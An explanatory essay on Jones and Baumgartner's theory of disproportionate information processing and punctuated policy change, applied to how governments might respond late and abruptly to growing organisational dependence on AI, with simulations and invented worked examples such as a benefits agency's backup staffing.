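# Disproportionate Information Processing and Government Responses to Growing AI Dependence

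## Background: punctuated policy change and AI dependence

Disproportionate information processing is the tendency of governments to do too little about most signs of trouble and too much about a few. In the early 2000s, the political scientists Bryan Jones and Frank Baumgartner made it the basis of a general theory to explain why public policy in most fields barely moves for years and then changes a great deal at once. Their evidence came from American budgets and from fields such as nuclear power, but this pattern would matter for any problem that builds up slowly. Dependence on artificial intelligence may be such a problem, because people, firms and public bodies hand work to AI systems one task at a time, and no single step gives a government much reason to act.

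### Incrementalism and its limits

Jones and Baumgartner set out to replace incrementalism, an older view that policy changes through small adjustments to existing policy. In its classic statement, *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Charles Lindblom (1959) imagines an administrator responsible for policy on inflation. The administrator could try to rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, then list every possible policy and work out which one served those values best. Alternatively, the administrator could try to keep prices level, consider a few other goals and disregard the rest.

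Lindblom (1961) argued in *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* that governments mostly make policy in small steps, and have good reason to. The federal budget of the time ran to 2,000 pages, with many thousands more of committee hearings, and Lindblom doubted that any person or committee could make all the comparisons a full review would require. Officials therefore consider only policies a little different from the existing ones, compare them only where they differ, and treat each choice as one in a series. They leave out important consequences, which Lindblom thought acceptable as long as somebody else attends to them. For example, a president might plan a highway programme with defence, congestion and economic development in mind. State representatives and toll-road authorities would defend their own interests in Congress, and years later churchmen would notice that people were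 driving on Sundays and look for a remedy. Lindblom conceded that a neglected value might move nobody to act for a decade, until the danger to it became clear. That delay weakens his argument only slightly if the harm is easy to undo, but considerably more if the harm becomes harder to reverse in the meantime.

Aaron Wildavsky and others carried the idea into the study of budgets. Each agency starts from last year's sum, its "base", and expects a fair share of any increase. Jones and Baumgartner, in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, write the model in its simplest form as

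Pₜ = Pₜ₋₁ + eₜ

where Pₜ is policy in year t, Pₜ₋₁ is policy the year before, and eₜ is a random adjustment. If each adjustment is the sum of many separate influences, the changes will follow the bell-shaped normal curve: moderate changes are fairly common and huge ones almost never happen. A variant of the model lets every budget grow with the economy, by roughly 4 percent a year in the American case. That moves the centre of the curve and leaves its shape alone.

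Jones and Baumgartner collected the yearly changes in each category of American federal spending authority from 1947 to 2003. They found far more tiny changes than a normal distribution would have, fewer moderate ones, and more very large ones.

*Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) recounts that Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky found in 1966 that an agency's usual budget rule sometimes lapsed briefly and was sometimes replaced by a new one, but left these breaks out of their model. By 1974 they accepted that budgets respond to social needs "only after sufficient pressure has built up to cause abrupt changes", though they attributed these changes to outside events. Incrementalism failed as a full account because it could not account for the largest changes, which are often the ones people most want explained. Even so, a later reassessment, *Incrementalism Dead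 yet Flourishing*, concludes that the evidence behind Lindblom's critique of comprehensive planning has grown stronger since 1959, while the case for incrementalism as an alternative is more mixed.

### Punctuated equilibrium

Baumgartner and Jones published their first answer in their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. They took the name "punctuated equilibrium" from palaeontology, where Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould had used it for species that change little for long periods and then change quickly. In policy, a punctuation is a large, abrupt change after a long period of small ones.

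The book grew out of research on eight American issues, among them nuclear power, pesticides, smoking and child abuse. In their proposal for the book, *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) recall that in 1955 Americans expected nuclear electricity to be "too cheap to meter". Two decades later, after billions of dollars of public and private spending, they thought nuclear power was dangerous.

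No political system can discuss everything at once, so most issues stay with small communities of specialists, made up of agency officials, members of the relevant legislative committee, and the affected industry. Baumgartner and colleagues call such a community a policy monopoly when a single interest dominates it. A policy monopoly relies on a simple, favourable public image, such as nuclear power as economic progress, which gives outsiders little reason to interfere. Pressure for change meets resistance or small concessions, and policy settles down again. This process is negative feedback, which is also how a thermostat works.

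A policy monopoly can collapse when the policy's public image changes. Opponents of nuclear power stressed danger and environmental damage, and people who had stayed out of the debate began to feel entitled to a say. Advocates whom one committee turns away can try another, or go to a court or a state government. Most newcomers want change, and their arrival draws in others, a process known as positive feedback. They may also set up institutions, which remain after the public has lost interest.

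Federal crime policy followed this pattern in the late 1960s. Press coverage, public concern and congressional hearings rose together during a period of major urban disorder. Congress passed a large crime bill in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Crime was also rising, but Baumgartner and colleagues give more weight to the surge of attention. They do not claim to know whether coverage, concern or hearings rose first.

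A small trigger can produce a large policy change. Baumgartner and colleagues compare policy to a pile of sand onto which grains fall slowly and steadily, causing many small slides and a few huge ones. A punctuation can follow a single shocking event or an accumulation of minor ones. It may also never come, since reforms that reach the national agenda often lose momentum before anyone enacts them.

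### Why attention is scarce

Incrementalism and its successor both rest on bounded rationality, an idea from the economist and political scientist Herbert Simon. People try to choose sensibly, but they can notice, remember and compare only so much. Lindblom and Wildavsky took this to imply that policy changes in small steps. Jones added that because people consciously attend to only one or a few things at a time, a shift of attention can reverse a choice even when their preferences stay the same. Governments have a similar limit. Their specialist communities can work on thousands of issues at once, while Congress and the president take up the major ones a few at a time.

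Policymakers seldom lack information, although economists often treat it as a good that a buyer must pay someone to find. Jones and Baumgartner (2005) point out in *The Politics of Attention* that interest groups, agencies and think tanks give officials information unasked, because any that keep quiet leave their competitors unopposed. Congress also maintains its own analysts so that it need not rely on the executive branch. The difficulty is choosing which information to consider. Jones and Baumgartner give the example of Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American personnel abused detainees. Policymakers had plenty of information that pointed to problems there, but they treated it as irrelevant until photographs appeared.

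Jones and Baumgartner built their more general 2005 theory from these elements. They define a signal as a detectable change in the world, which becomes "news" only when somebody attends to it. If officials took in every signal and responded to each according to its importance, policy would change through modest corrections and incrementalism would be right. Jones and Baumgartner therefore treat incrementalism as a special case of their model. Real officials watch a few signals and neglect others. The accumulated error, which is the gap between the response that the full set of signals warranted and what the government has done, then grows from one period to the next. Once officials can no longer ignore it, they try to catch up all at once. Jones and Baumgartner describe the resulting path as "continually underadjusting and then overcorrecting". Vetoes, bargaining and other institutional friction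 hold the response back further.

This later version covers more cases than the 1993 one. Errors can pile up just because the people in charge are busy with something else, even if nobody is defending a policy monopoly.

### AI use, delegation and dependence

Applying these ideas to AI requires being clear about what is supposed to be building up. AI use is any activity in which someone employs an AI system. AI delegation means handing the system a task or a decision. AI dependence means that an organisation could not keep performing a function acceptably without the system.

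How much an organisation uses AI can differ widely from how much it depends on it. In an imaginary company, twelve people in the correspondence office use a chatbot all day to draft letters and summarise meetings. When the service fails one morning, they write the letters themselves, as they did a year earlier, and finish late. They use AI heavily but depend on it little. The payroll team runs an AI system for twenty minutes a month to apply tax and overtime rules to the pay of 3,000 employees. The two clerks who knew the rules have retired and the company has cancelled its older software, so if the system fails on payday, nobody there can work out what people are owed. A survey of hours spent with AI would wrongly rank the correspondence office as more dependent than the payroll team.

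They differ in withdrawal cost, meaning the time, money and lost service involved in running the function without its AI system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, treats dependence similarly. An organisation can keep the legal authority and the physical means to switch a system off, and still find it very hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. The practical test is whether it could reverse the delegation. Fallback systems, retained expertise and rehearsed transitions lower the withdrawal cost, so the payroll team could reduce its dependence by keeping one trained clerk, without using the AI system any less.

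*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, draws a similar distinction for individuals. It does not count very long conversations or use across many areas of life as dependency by themselves, provided the person still functions independently and has other resources. It also separates relying on the AI being available from habitually asking it to approve one's decisions, which it classes as delegation of judgement. The study mainly concerns personal and emotional reliance, so it supports the distinction but offers little evidence about offices or governments.

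Dependence need not be harmful either. Offices depend on electricity, and few people think they should regularly practise working without it. According to *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026), which examines how working with AI changes people's abilities, the capabilities humans should keep depend on the role. People can give up some functions with little consequence, but others need somebody who can still contest a result, supervise the system or recover from a failure. A government that wanted to respond in proportion would therefore need to know where people depend on AI as well as how much.

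### Gradual disempowerment

The most far-reaching worry about slow delegation is that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue for this hypothesis in *Gradual Disempowerment*. All three serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because running them has required human labour and thought. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.

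In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, because they include feedback that worsens the risks but omit feedback that would check them, such as political mobilisation and social conflict. This is a strong objection to any forecast of an uninterrupted slide. It leaves open when opposition would arrive and whether it would help much, and Jones and Baumgartner's theory helps answer both questions.

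### Three claims about the response

The theory suggests that governments will do little while AI dependence grows and will then act suddenly and clumsily. The delay, the suddenness and the clumsiness are three separate claims that need different evidence.

Governments respond late. To test this, one has to identify a time when the available signals already justified action and show that governments held back.

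The response is abrupt compared with earlier policy in the same field. After years of guidance notes and minor amendments, a government makes a major change within a short period.

The cost or target of the response does not fit the problem, and judging this requires an independent estimate of what the problem warranted.

A government's response can be late, abrupt or disproportionate without being the other two. For example, a government might ignore hospitals' reliance on AI for ten years and then, within a few months, require every hospital to keep enough trained staff to work without it. This response would be late and abrupt, but it might be roughly proportionate to the dependence that had built up by then. Another government might act early but disproportionately by banning something harmless.

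Jones and Baumgartner did not apply their theory to AI dependence in these works, so that application is an inference. Their theory also describes patterns of change. Baumgartner and colleagues think tracing the precise causes of every change in a national budget is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, so they test predictions about how changes of different sizes are distributed across many programmes and years. Even if the theory is right, it cannot be used to predict when a punctuation in AI policy will occur, or to guarantee that one will.

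## How officials weigh many signals and leave slow ones out

Officials can neglect a problem long before anyone vetoes or delays a response to it. Jones and Baumgartner attribute this early neglect to cognitive costs, the limits on what people and organisations can attend to at once. An official who does not realise that a decision is due will not look for more information or start bargaining over a solution.

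Separate units of a government can work on many problems in parallel, but matters that are too contentious for one unit or that involve several go up to leaders, who take them one by one. Herbert Simon called this serial processing. Jones and Baumgartner suggest that an official who returns to a familiar issue first asks whether anything has gone badly wrong. If no crisis looms and nothing important is new, the existing policy continues, often without anyone consciously deciding to keep it. Leaders may also overlook a warning when their agenda is crowded that they would have considered in a quieter month.

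### A decision based on a weighted index

Once officials do turn to a problem, they have to combine many pieces of information about it, some more reliable than others. Economists do this openly when they build a consumer price index from the prices of many goods. Officials mostly do it in their heads, so Jones and Baumgartner call the result an implicit index. They write it as a weighted sum:

Lₜ = ω₁ₜI₁ₜ + ω₂ₜI₂ₜ + … + ωₙₜIₙₜ + gₜ

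Here Lₜ is the value of the index at time t, and I₁ₜ to Iₙₜ are the n indicators, such as a crime rate or the number of letters from constituents. Each ω (omega) is the weight on one indicator, and gₜ is random error. Ideally, a weight reflects how relevant the indicator is to the problem and how far one can trust it. The index then determines how much the decision changes:

Dₜ − Dₜ₋₁ = kLₜ + jₜ

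Dₜ is the present decision, such as the size of a budget, and Dₜ₋₁ is the previous one. The constant k converts index points into units of the decision, such as dollars, and jₜ is another random error. The weights have a time subscript because officials can change them from one decision to the next.

If officials kept the weights fairly even, policy changes would follow a normal curve, as in the incremental model, because each change would be the sum of many separate influences. This follows from the central limit theorem, which applies even when the individual influences are not normally distributed, provided that they are not closely related and no single one dominates. Wars and financial crises, for example, are far from normally distributed, since most years are quiet and a few are terrible. But in most years a rise in one indicator partly offsets a fall in another, and they rarely all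 jump in the same direction at once.

Jones and Baumgartner checked this with a simulation. They drew 10,000 random values for each of five variables, then distorted them by raising three of the variables to the third, fifth and seventh powers and applying a logarithm and an exponential to the other two. Some of the distorted variables resemble problems that stay small up to a point and then grow steeply. They then added the five together with equal weights and measured the kurtosis of the sum, which is higher when extreme values are more common. It was 2.94, compared with 3 for a normal curve, and the sum did not differ significantly from a normal curve in statistical tests.

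They infer from this that an erratic world alone cannot explain erratic budgets. If officials responded evenly to at least a few indicators, budgets would change more smoothly than they do. The inference is weaker when one event, such as a world war or a depression, moves many indicators together.

### Indicator lock

People tend to focus on one indicator and neglect the rest, a habit that Jones and Baumgartner call indicator lock. The favoured indicator may be a party leader's position, or a phrase such as "the axis of evil" that stands in for a complicated situation. People also grow attached to an indicator and keep using it after it stops being reliable.

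Whole governments can drop an indicator by consensus. For much of American history, politicians fought over whether interest rates favoured lenders or borrowers. Rates still affect the two groups differently, but Jones and Baumgartner observe that the modern debate is about growth and inflation, so distribution now gets almost no weight. This made the decision easier because officials had fewer trade-offs to consider. Two goals involve one trade-off, three involve three, and five involve ten.

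To simulate indicator lock, Jones and Baumgartner kept the same five kinds of variable but changed the weights to 0.8 for the cubed variable and 0.05 for each of the others. Kurtosis rose to 5.65, with more values close to the centre and more at the extremes. They conclude that the weights must be responsible, but acknowledge that they have only simulations and no proof.

The weights only partly explain this result, however. When one indicator dominates an index, the index's distribution mostly follows that indicator's, and Jones and Baumgartner accept that a normally distributed dominant indicator would have brought the result closer to normal. A variable spread evenly between two limits has a kurtosis of about 1.8, so an official who relied almost entirely on one would produce fewer extreme changes than a normal curve. The reported kurtosis of 5.65 is also higher than their description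 implies. The same article reports 3.70 for a cubed variable of this kind, and adding small amounts of the other four would barely change that. The simulation is therefore better evidence that uneven weights can produce extreme changes than of how extreme they would be.

It also holds the weights fixed. Their verbal argument depends more on what happens when the weights change.

### How errors build up and attention shifts

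An official who monitors only some indicators is in effect assuming that the others move in much the same way. If they don't, the official's understanding of the problem becomes less accurate over time, even when every monitored indicator is accurate. Ignoring an indicator is reasonable while it is low, but an official who has stopped looking at it will not see it rise. Each year the accumulated error grows by the difference between the response warranted by the full index and the response produced by the partial one.

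When officials finally notice the neglected indicator, they go from giving it almost no weight to giving it a great deal. Jones and Baumgartner call this "alarmed discovery", a phrase they take from Anthony Downs. Their example is the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, had noticed auditing problems by the mid-1990s and proposed tighter rules, which Congress rejected. Even after the energy company Enron collapsed, the House of Representatives voted 222 to 205 in April 2002 against sending a weak reform bill back for strengthening. That summer there was another scandal at the telecommunications company WorldCom, and in July the House accepted a much stronger bill by 423 to 3. There had been no election between the votes, so most of the members who changed course were the same people, now giving far more weight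 to corporate fraud.

Warnings about Abu Ghraib began at least ten months before the photographs appeared. Amnesty International had raised many of the allegations in June 2003, according to HISTORY.com's *U.S. media release graphic photos of American soldiers abusing Iraqi prisoners* (2020). On November 1, the Associated Press distributed a major story about abuse at three prison camps, including Abu Ghraib. Five days later, the Red Cross reported abuse to Brigadier General Janis Karpinski, according to Government Executive's *A Scandal Unfolds* (2004). In January 2004, a military policeman, Joseph Darby, gave an investigator a disc of photographs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Early Warnings Missed*. The American command then announced an investigation in a single paragraph. A search by American Journalism Review found that most news outlets ignored the announcement or covered it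 briefly. CBS broadcast photographs of the abuse on April 28, and for many days Congress and the press discussed little else.

These dates support Jones and Baumgartner's account of Congress and the press, but the account fits the army less well. *Chronology of Investigations* (2004), an official American timeline, dates the criminal investigation to January 14 and the charges against six people to March 20, more than a month before the broadcast. One part of the government was already acting while its leaders and the public paid little attention, as one might expect when separate units work in parallel. Some of the evidence was also confidential, including a summary that the Red Cross gave American officials in February. For most people, the photographs were new evidence as well as a vivid reminder of old reports. Judging whether a government responded late therefore requires knowing which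 officials had the information, and when.

### An invented example: backup staff at a benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to assess claims. Each year an official decides how many extra people to train and employ so the agency could process claims by hand if the system failed. The official has five indicators: productivity, cost, complaints, security incidents, and the share of a normal day's claims that staff could process without the system. The agency measures this share in an annual drill.

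The official scores each year's news. A positive score is a reason to add backup staff, and a negative score is a reason to cut them. Good productivity scores −3 and lower costs score −1, because both make the system look like a success. Complaints and security incidents score +2 each. To keep the arithmetic simple, these four scores stay the same every year and add up to zero.

Before the first year, staff could process 90 percent of a day's claims by hand. The share then falls by 12 percentage points a year, as experienced people leave and others lose practice. Each annual fall scores +2. A balanced index, with a weight of 0.2 on each indicator, would come to

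0.2 × (−3 − 1 + 2 + 2 + 2) = 0.4

If k is 5 employees per point, the agency should add two people a year. Each could process 6 percent of a day's claims, so together they would exactly make up for the year's loss. But the official files the drill results without ever using them, so their weight is zero. The other four indicators cancel out, so the agency adds nobody.

| Year | Claims staff could process by hand | Staff added | Staff a balanced index would add | Accumulated error |
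|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 0 | 2 | 2 staff |
| 2 | 66% | 0 | 2 | 4 staff |
| 3 | 54% | 0 | 2 | 6 staff |
| 4 | 42% | 0 | 2 | 8 staff |
| 5 | 30% | 0 | 2 | 10 staff |

After five years the agency is ten people short, although its need grew by no more than two people in any year. A long outage in year six alarms the official, who raises the weight on the drill to 0.8 and cuts the others to 0.05. With the same yearly scores, the index now comes to 1.6 and the agency adds eight people a year. In year six this response is late and abrupt but not excessive, because the agency still has fewer backup staff than it needs. If the official keeps the new weights, the agency will have a surplus of two by the end of year seven and eight by the end of year eight.

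### Why slow trends are easy to omit

The official in this example had a drill result but ignored it. Many organisations would not even include a slow trend in their list of indicators, and Jones and Baumgartner's work helps explain why.

Slow changes usually have no date by which somebody has to act. This follows fairly directly from Jones and Baumgartner's rule that officials repeat the existing policy unless a crisis looms or something major is new. A loss of 12 percentage points a year may never look like a crisis in the year it happens. It is a modest inference that growing AI dependence would also lack a natural deadline.

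A slow trend may also have no identifiable victim. Jones and Baumgartner argue that emotion directs attention, and that leaders often notice a problem because constituents or organised groups are angry about it. They also argue that policymakers tend to ignore a possible effect when no constituency insists on it. This suggests that AI dependence would attract little anger while the systems work, because a clerk who is gradually forgetting the benefit rules has suffered no obvious harm and claimants are still getting their money.

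Often nobody is responsible for dealing with the trend. Jones and Baumgartner make this point about terrorism before September 2001, when an agency without a specific mission to address it had little reason to change its habits and make it a priority. Applying this to AI is again an inference. A finance office may be responsible for a system's cost and a security team for break-ins, while neither has the job of checking whether anyone could still do the work by hand.

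Their work gives the least support to the idea that benefits appear first. They say only that an indicator can be trivial at one time and important later. It is an inference that the savings from an AI system tend to show up in the first year's accounts, while lost skills go unnoticed until somebody needs them. If that is right, the indicators officials already watch could mislead them, because each task handed to the system might raise productivity while reducing the ability to work without it.

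People sometimes neglect a problem because they have reasons to keep it out of view, not only because their attention is limited. Eric Patashnik, in *Agenda Setting and the Politics of Information* (2016), a symposium on a later book by Baumgartner and Jones, reports a survey of more than 150 professional policy analysts in Washington. Only 6 percent called a lack of information a very important reason for Congress's failure to solve problems, which supports the view that information is plentiful. But 71 percent blamed partisan polarisation and 48 percent blamed pressure from interest groups. The survey also described an imaginary study, published in a prestigious journal, which found that a federal transport programme wasted a great deal of money. Forty-six percent of the analysts were at least somewhat confident that the relevant committee chairs would hear of the study, and 4 percent were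 at least somewhat confident that Congress would seriously try to replace the programme.

Patashnik suspects that interest groups with a stake in the existing programme explain most of that gap. He also describes a federal health agency that found no evidence to support the routine use of spinal-fusion surgery. Back surgeons objected strongly, and Congress cut the agency's funding and curbed its authority. Baumgartner and Jones doubt that the system is generally so crass. Still, a company that sells an AI system, or a manager who has taken credit for the savings, could have similar reasons to play down a bad drill result. Then measuring the trend and showing officials the result would not be enough to change the decision.

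## How institutional friction stores up a response and releases it

An official can notice a slow-moving problem, judge it correctly and still get nothing done, because other people have to agree. In Jones and Baumgartner's model of institutional friction, neglect and obstruction hold back a response in much the same way, and a government that does slightly too little every year can end up making one very large change. A small extension of the model also shows when that change never comes.

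### Four costs of making a decision

Jones and Baumgartner distinguish four costs, starting with the cognitive costs that cause indicator lock. Information costs are the costs of finding out more once somebody wants to decide. Decision costs are the costs of reaching agreement, including bargaining and any constitutional hurdles. Transaction costs come after the agreement, such as the cost of checking that everyone keeps to it.

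The benefits agency in the earlier example could face all four. The official has to notice the drill results and pay for a study of how many backup staff an outage would require. The finance ministry and the legislature have to approve the money. After that, somebody has to hire the staff and keep managers from moving them to other work.

Every organisation has cognitive and information costs, but decision and transaction costs depend heavily on its rules. Jones and Baumgartner think that in advanced democracies the costs of reaching an agreement usually far exceed those of carrying it out, so they count transaction costs as part of decision costs. The costs also rise as a proposal advances. Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003) point out in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* that getting a hearing on a bill is easier than getting a vote, and getting the bill through one house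 of Congress is easier than enacting it. Jones and Baumgartner do not regard this as a defect, since the framers of the American constitution wanted a government that would not react to every shift in opinion.

Voting rules can turn a gradual change in opinion into a sudden change in policy. Suppose a chamber of 100 members needs 60 votes to pass a bill, and two more members start to support it each year. At 58 votes, the law stays as it is. A year later the whole bill passes, although opinion moved no faster that year than in any other. Jones and Baumgartner take this point from formal studies of Congress, in which policy changes abruptly once opinion crosses a "pivot point".

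Their main historical example is Social Security, the American public pension. Congress overhauled the programme in 1939 but made only two very minor changes before 1950, one for wartime merchant seamen and one for the survivors of veterans killed in the war. Yet Presidents Roosevelt and Truman both urged reform, advisory commissions recommended it, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. Expansion would also have helped to pay for the war, because workers would have paid contributions long before they drew pensions. In August 1950 Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77 percent and covered many more people. Real spending on the programme grew by 3 percent in fiscal year 1950, 25 percent in 1951 and 37 percent in 1952.

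Decision costs explain only part of this delay. Cognitive costs also mattered. Members introduced just 17 bills in 1943 because other matters took up their attention. Whether the 1950 increase was excessive depends on its size relative to what pensioners needed by then, which depended partly on how far prices had risen since 1939.

*Political Institutions, Punctuated Equilibrium Theory and Policy Disasters* (2021) examines financial crises and natural and technological disasters in seventy countries over sixty years. The risk of disaster tended to be higher in countries where more actors could veto a policy, and in countries where information flowed less well to the government. This fits the idea that errors build up when governments have difficulty acting or getting information, though a comparison between countries cannot show that accumulated error caused any particular disaster.

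### How costs change the response to a signal

Jones and Baumgartner describe three ways in which a government might convert a signal, S, into a response, R. Without any costs, the response would simply be proportional to the signal:

R = βS

Here β (beta) is a constant. If it is 1, the response equals the signal. If acting has a fixed cost, C, the government does nothing until the signal is strong enough to cover that cost, and from then on its response is smaller by the same amount each time:

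R = βS − C

Jones and Baumgartner consider a fixed cost unrealistic, because opponents have to go to some trouble to block a proposal and do not always bother. They prefer a version in which the cost interacts with the signal:

R = βS × C

In this version C has to vary with the signal, since a constant C would leave the response proportional. Jones and Baumgartner do not claim to know its exact form. They expect it to reduce responses to weak signals and magnify responses to strong ones, because people who might have resisted a major change may join its supporters and push for more than the signal warrants. Their reasoning is less convincing for weak signals, because if opponents ignore minor changes, those changes ought to be easy to make.

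They also say that a fixed cost would make little difference to the overall pattern, which seems wrong. A government with a fixed cost does not respond to weak signals, so it too has long quiet periods. If signals follow a normal curve and the cost is one standard deviation, the responses have a kurtosis of about 12, compared with 3 for the signals themselves.

To simulate a cost that interacts with the signal, Jones and Baumgartner cubed the signal once for cognitive costs, then cubed the result for institutional costs. Cubing shrinks signals below 1 and enlarges those above it. Jones and Baumgartner call the choice of a cube arbitrary, but any curve that bends upwards would work similarly.

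| Signal | Response with no cost | Response with a fixed cost of 1 | Signal cubed once | Signal cubed twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 512 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 27 | 19,683 |

They applied this to 10,000 random signals drawn from a normal curve, with a kurtosis of 2.998. Cubing the signals once raised the kurtosis to 36.3, and cubing them again raised it to 977.

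Jones and Baumgartner also tried other curves for cognitive costs. A square-root curve, which represents officials who react strongly at first and then calm down, lowered kurtosis to 2.5. Cubing the result to add institutional costs brought kurtosis back up to 7.5. They cannot rule out that officials sometimes react strongly at first, but they expect delay to be more common.

The exact kurtosis values mean little because a handful of draws largely determine them. Jones and colleagues warn that kurtosis is too sensitive to extreme values to describe the whole shape of a distribution. In theory, cubing a normal variable twice gives a kurtosis of about 187,000, but the kurtosis of a sample of 10,000 cannot go much above 10,000. The simulation still supports the ranking, in which each added layer of cost makes extreme responses more common relative to moderate ones.

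However, the simulation cannot show that neglected problems come back later, because it has no memory. When a signal of 0.5 gets a response of 0.125, the rest disappears. The large responses come entirely from the cubing, which turns a signal of 2 into a response of 8, so the simulation assumes that governments exaggerate strong signals.

### A simulation that carries signals forward

The political scientist James Stimson suggested and programmed a second simulation for Jones and Baumgartner, which keeps track of whatever the government has not yet dealt with. Each period runs as follows:

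1. The program draws a new signal at random from a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The signal can be positive or negative.
2. It adds the accumulated error from earlier periods to get a total signal.
3. If the total signal is above the threshold, C, the government responds to all of it. Otherwise the government responds only to a share of it, λ.
4. The program multiplies the response by β, which amplifies it if β is above 1 and weakens it if β is below 1.
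5. Any part of the signal that got no response becomes the accumulated error for the next period.

If λ is 0, the government does nothing below the threshold, which Jones and Baumgartner call gridlock. If λ is 1, it always responds in full and there is no friction. They measure the threshold, C, in standard deviations. With C at 1, about a third of new signals are strong enough to get a full response on their own. With C at 3, only about 1 in 370 are, so a full response usually depends on accumulated error. That error can also shrink without any action, because a negative signal cancels part of a positive total. Jones and Baumgartner compare this to a situation that "blows over".

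Jones and Baumgartner ran the simulation for a million periods at a time. Whenever the threshold, C, was at least 1 and there was appreciable friction, the responses had a kurtosis above 3. Kurtosis rose as the threshold rose and as the partial response, λ, shrank. When λ was 1, kurtosis was 3 whatever the threshold. One run, with C at 3, λ at 0.4 and β at 1, looked much like actual American budget changes, although the distribution of the real changes had a sharper central peak and fatter tails. They conclude that friction alone cannot fully account for the budget changes, and they attribute the difference to what the simulation omits, mainly positive feedback.

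Their printed formula leaves it unclear whether a full response includes the accumulated error. It sets a full response equal to βSₜ, where Sₜ is the new signal for that period. Taken literally, the accumulated error would help to trigger a full response without making it any larger. But they write that the unanswered part of a signal "is added to the next period's signal strength", and that the response depends on friction from earlier periods as well as on the new signal, which implies that a full response includes the accumulated error. The calculations below follow the text, and assume that a full response reduces the accumulated error to zero.

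The kurtosis of 370.89 that Jones and Baumgartner report for the run resembling the budget record also appears too high for the printed settings. With λ at 0.4 and β at 1, every response is between 0.4 and 1 times the signal that produced it. If those signals have a kurtosis of about 3, the kurtosis of the responses cannot exceed 3 ÷ 0.4⁴, or about 117. A government that ignored every signal below 3 and carried nothing forward would produce responses with a kurtosis of about 381, so the program may have used different settings from the printed ones. The reported figure is therefore poor evidence of how much difference accumulated error makes, and the calculations that follow do not rely on it.

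### A problem that grows by the same amount each year

The random signals in Stimson's simulation average zero, so many of them cancel out. Dependence on AI might instead grow for years without reversing. Jones and Baumgartner did not simulate a steady trend like this, but two of their comparisons from the natural sciences come close: a sandpile onto which grains fall steadily, and earthquakes, which happen because friction holds the plates of the earth's crust in place while pressure builds. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, stress that a violent earthquake results from this stored pressure, not from a momentary increase in the force on the plates.

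Suppose growing AI dependence adds 0.5 to the signal every year, with C at 3 and β at 1. These numbers are invented. The table compares two governments. While the total signal is below the threshold, one responds to a tenth of it and the other to a fifth.

| Year | Total signal, λ = 0.1 | Response, λ = 0.1 | Total signal, λ = 0.2 | Response, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
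| 2 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 1.36 | 0.14 | 1.22 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.72 | 0.17 | 1.48 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 2.05 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0.34 |
| 6 | 2.34 | 0.23 | 1.84 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 2.61 | 0.26 | 1.98 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 0.28 | 2.08 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 3.06 | 3.06 | 2.16 | 0.43 |

With λ at 0.1, the response rises slowly to 0.28 in year 8 and then jumps to 3.06 in year 9, even though the problem grows by 0.5 that year, as it does every year. The accumulated error then resets to zero, and the next jump comes in year 18.

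With λ at 0.2, there is no jump because the total signal levels off at 2.5, below the threshold. By then the government is responding to a fifth of that signal, or 0.5 a year, which is as fast as the problem grows. It stops falling further behind, but an accumulated error of 2.0 remains indefinitely.

The condition for a jump follows from the rule for the total signal. If s is the new signal each year and T is the total signal, then as long as T stays below the threshold

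Tₜ = s + (1 − λ)Tₜ₋₁

The total stops growing when Tₜ and Tₜ₋₁ are equal, which happens when T = s/λ. It approaches this level from below, so a jump comes only if

s/λ > C

In the example, s/λ is 5 when λ is 0.1, which is above the threshold of 3, and 2.5 when λ is 0.2, which is below it. s/λ equals the threshold when λ is one sixth. A small difference in how much a government does each year can therefore determine whether it ever makes a large change.

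A government that did nothing below the threshold would make its large change in year 7, two years earlier than one that responded to a tenth of the signal. With λ at 0.15, the large change would not come until year 15. Modest measures postpone the large change because they keep the total signal down, and if they are big enough they prevent it.

This result assumes that a partial response deals with part of the problem. A guidance note on AI that nobody follows would not reduce dependence, so it should count as no response in the model. In practice, it might still satisfy critics for a while. The model cannot represent this because it uses a single quantity for both the size of the problem and the pressure to act on it. If pressure fell while the problem kept growing, the government could act later than the model implies and have more to do then.

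### How a small incident can set off a large response

A government's total signal could level off at 2.5 and stay there for decades. Suppose an AI system used by several public bodies then fails for a week, adding 0.6 to that year's signal. The total rises to 3.1, which is above the threshold, so the government makes a response of size 3.1.

If the same failure had happened in year 1, the total signal would have been only 1.1. The government would have responded with 0.11 if λ were 0.1, or 0.22 if λ were 0.2. So the same incident can produce a response 14 or 28 times larger because of what the government left undone beforehand.

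The failure accounts for 0.6 of the total response of 3.1, that year's ordinary growth in dependence for 0.5, and accumulated error for 2.0. Someone who compared the response only with the failure would think it about five times too large. The failure explains why the government acted that year, but most of the response was overdue.

Even if a government would eventually jump without an incident, the incident needed to trigger the jump gets smaller as time passes. With λ at 0.1, an incident would have to add more than 2.5 to trigger a full response in year 1, but only more than about 0.15 by year 8. In a country where error has built up for a long time, the incident that finally leads to reform may therefore look too trivial to explain it.

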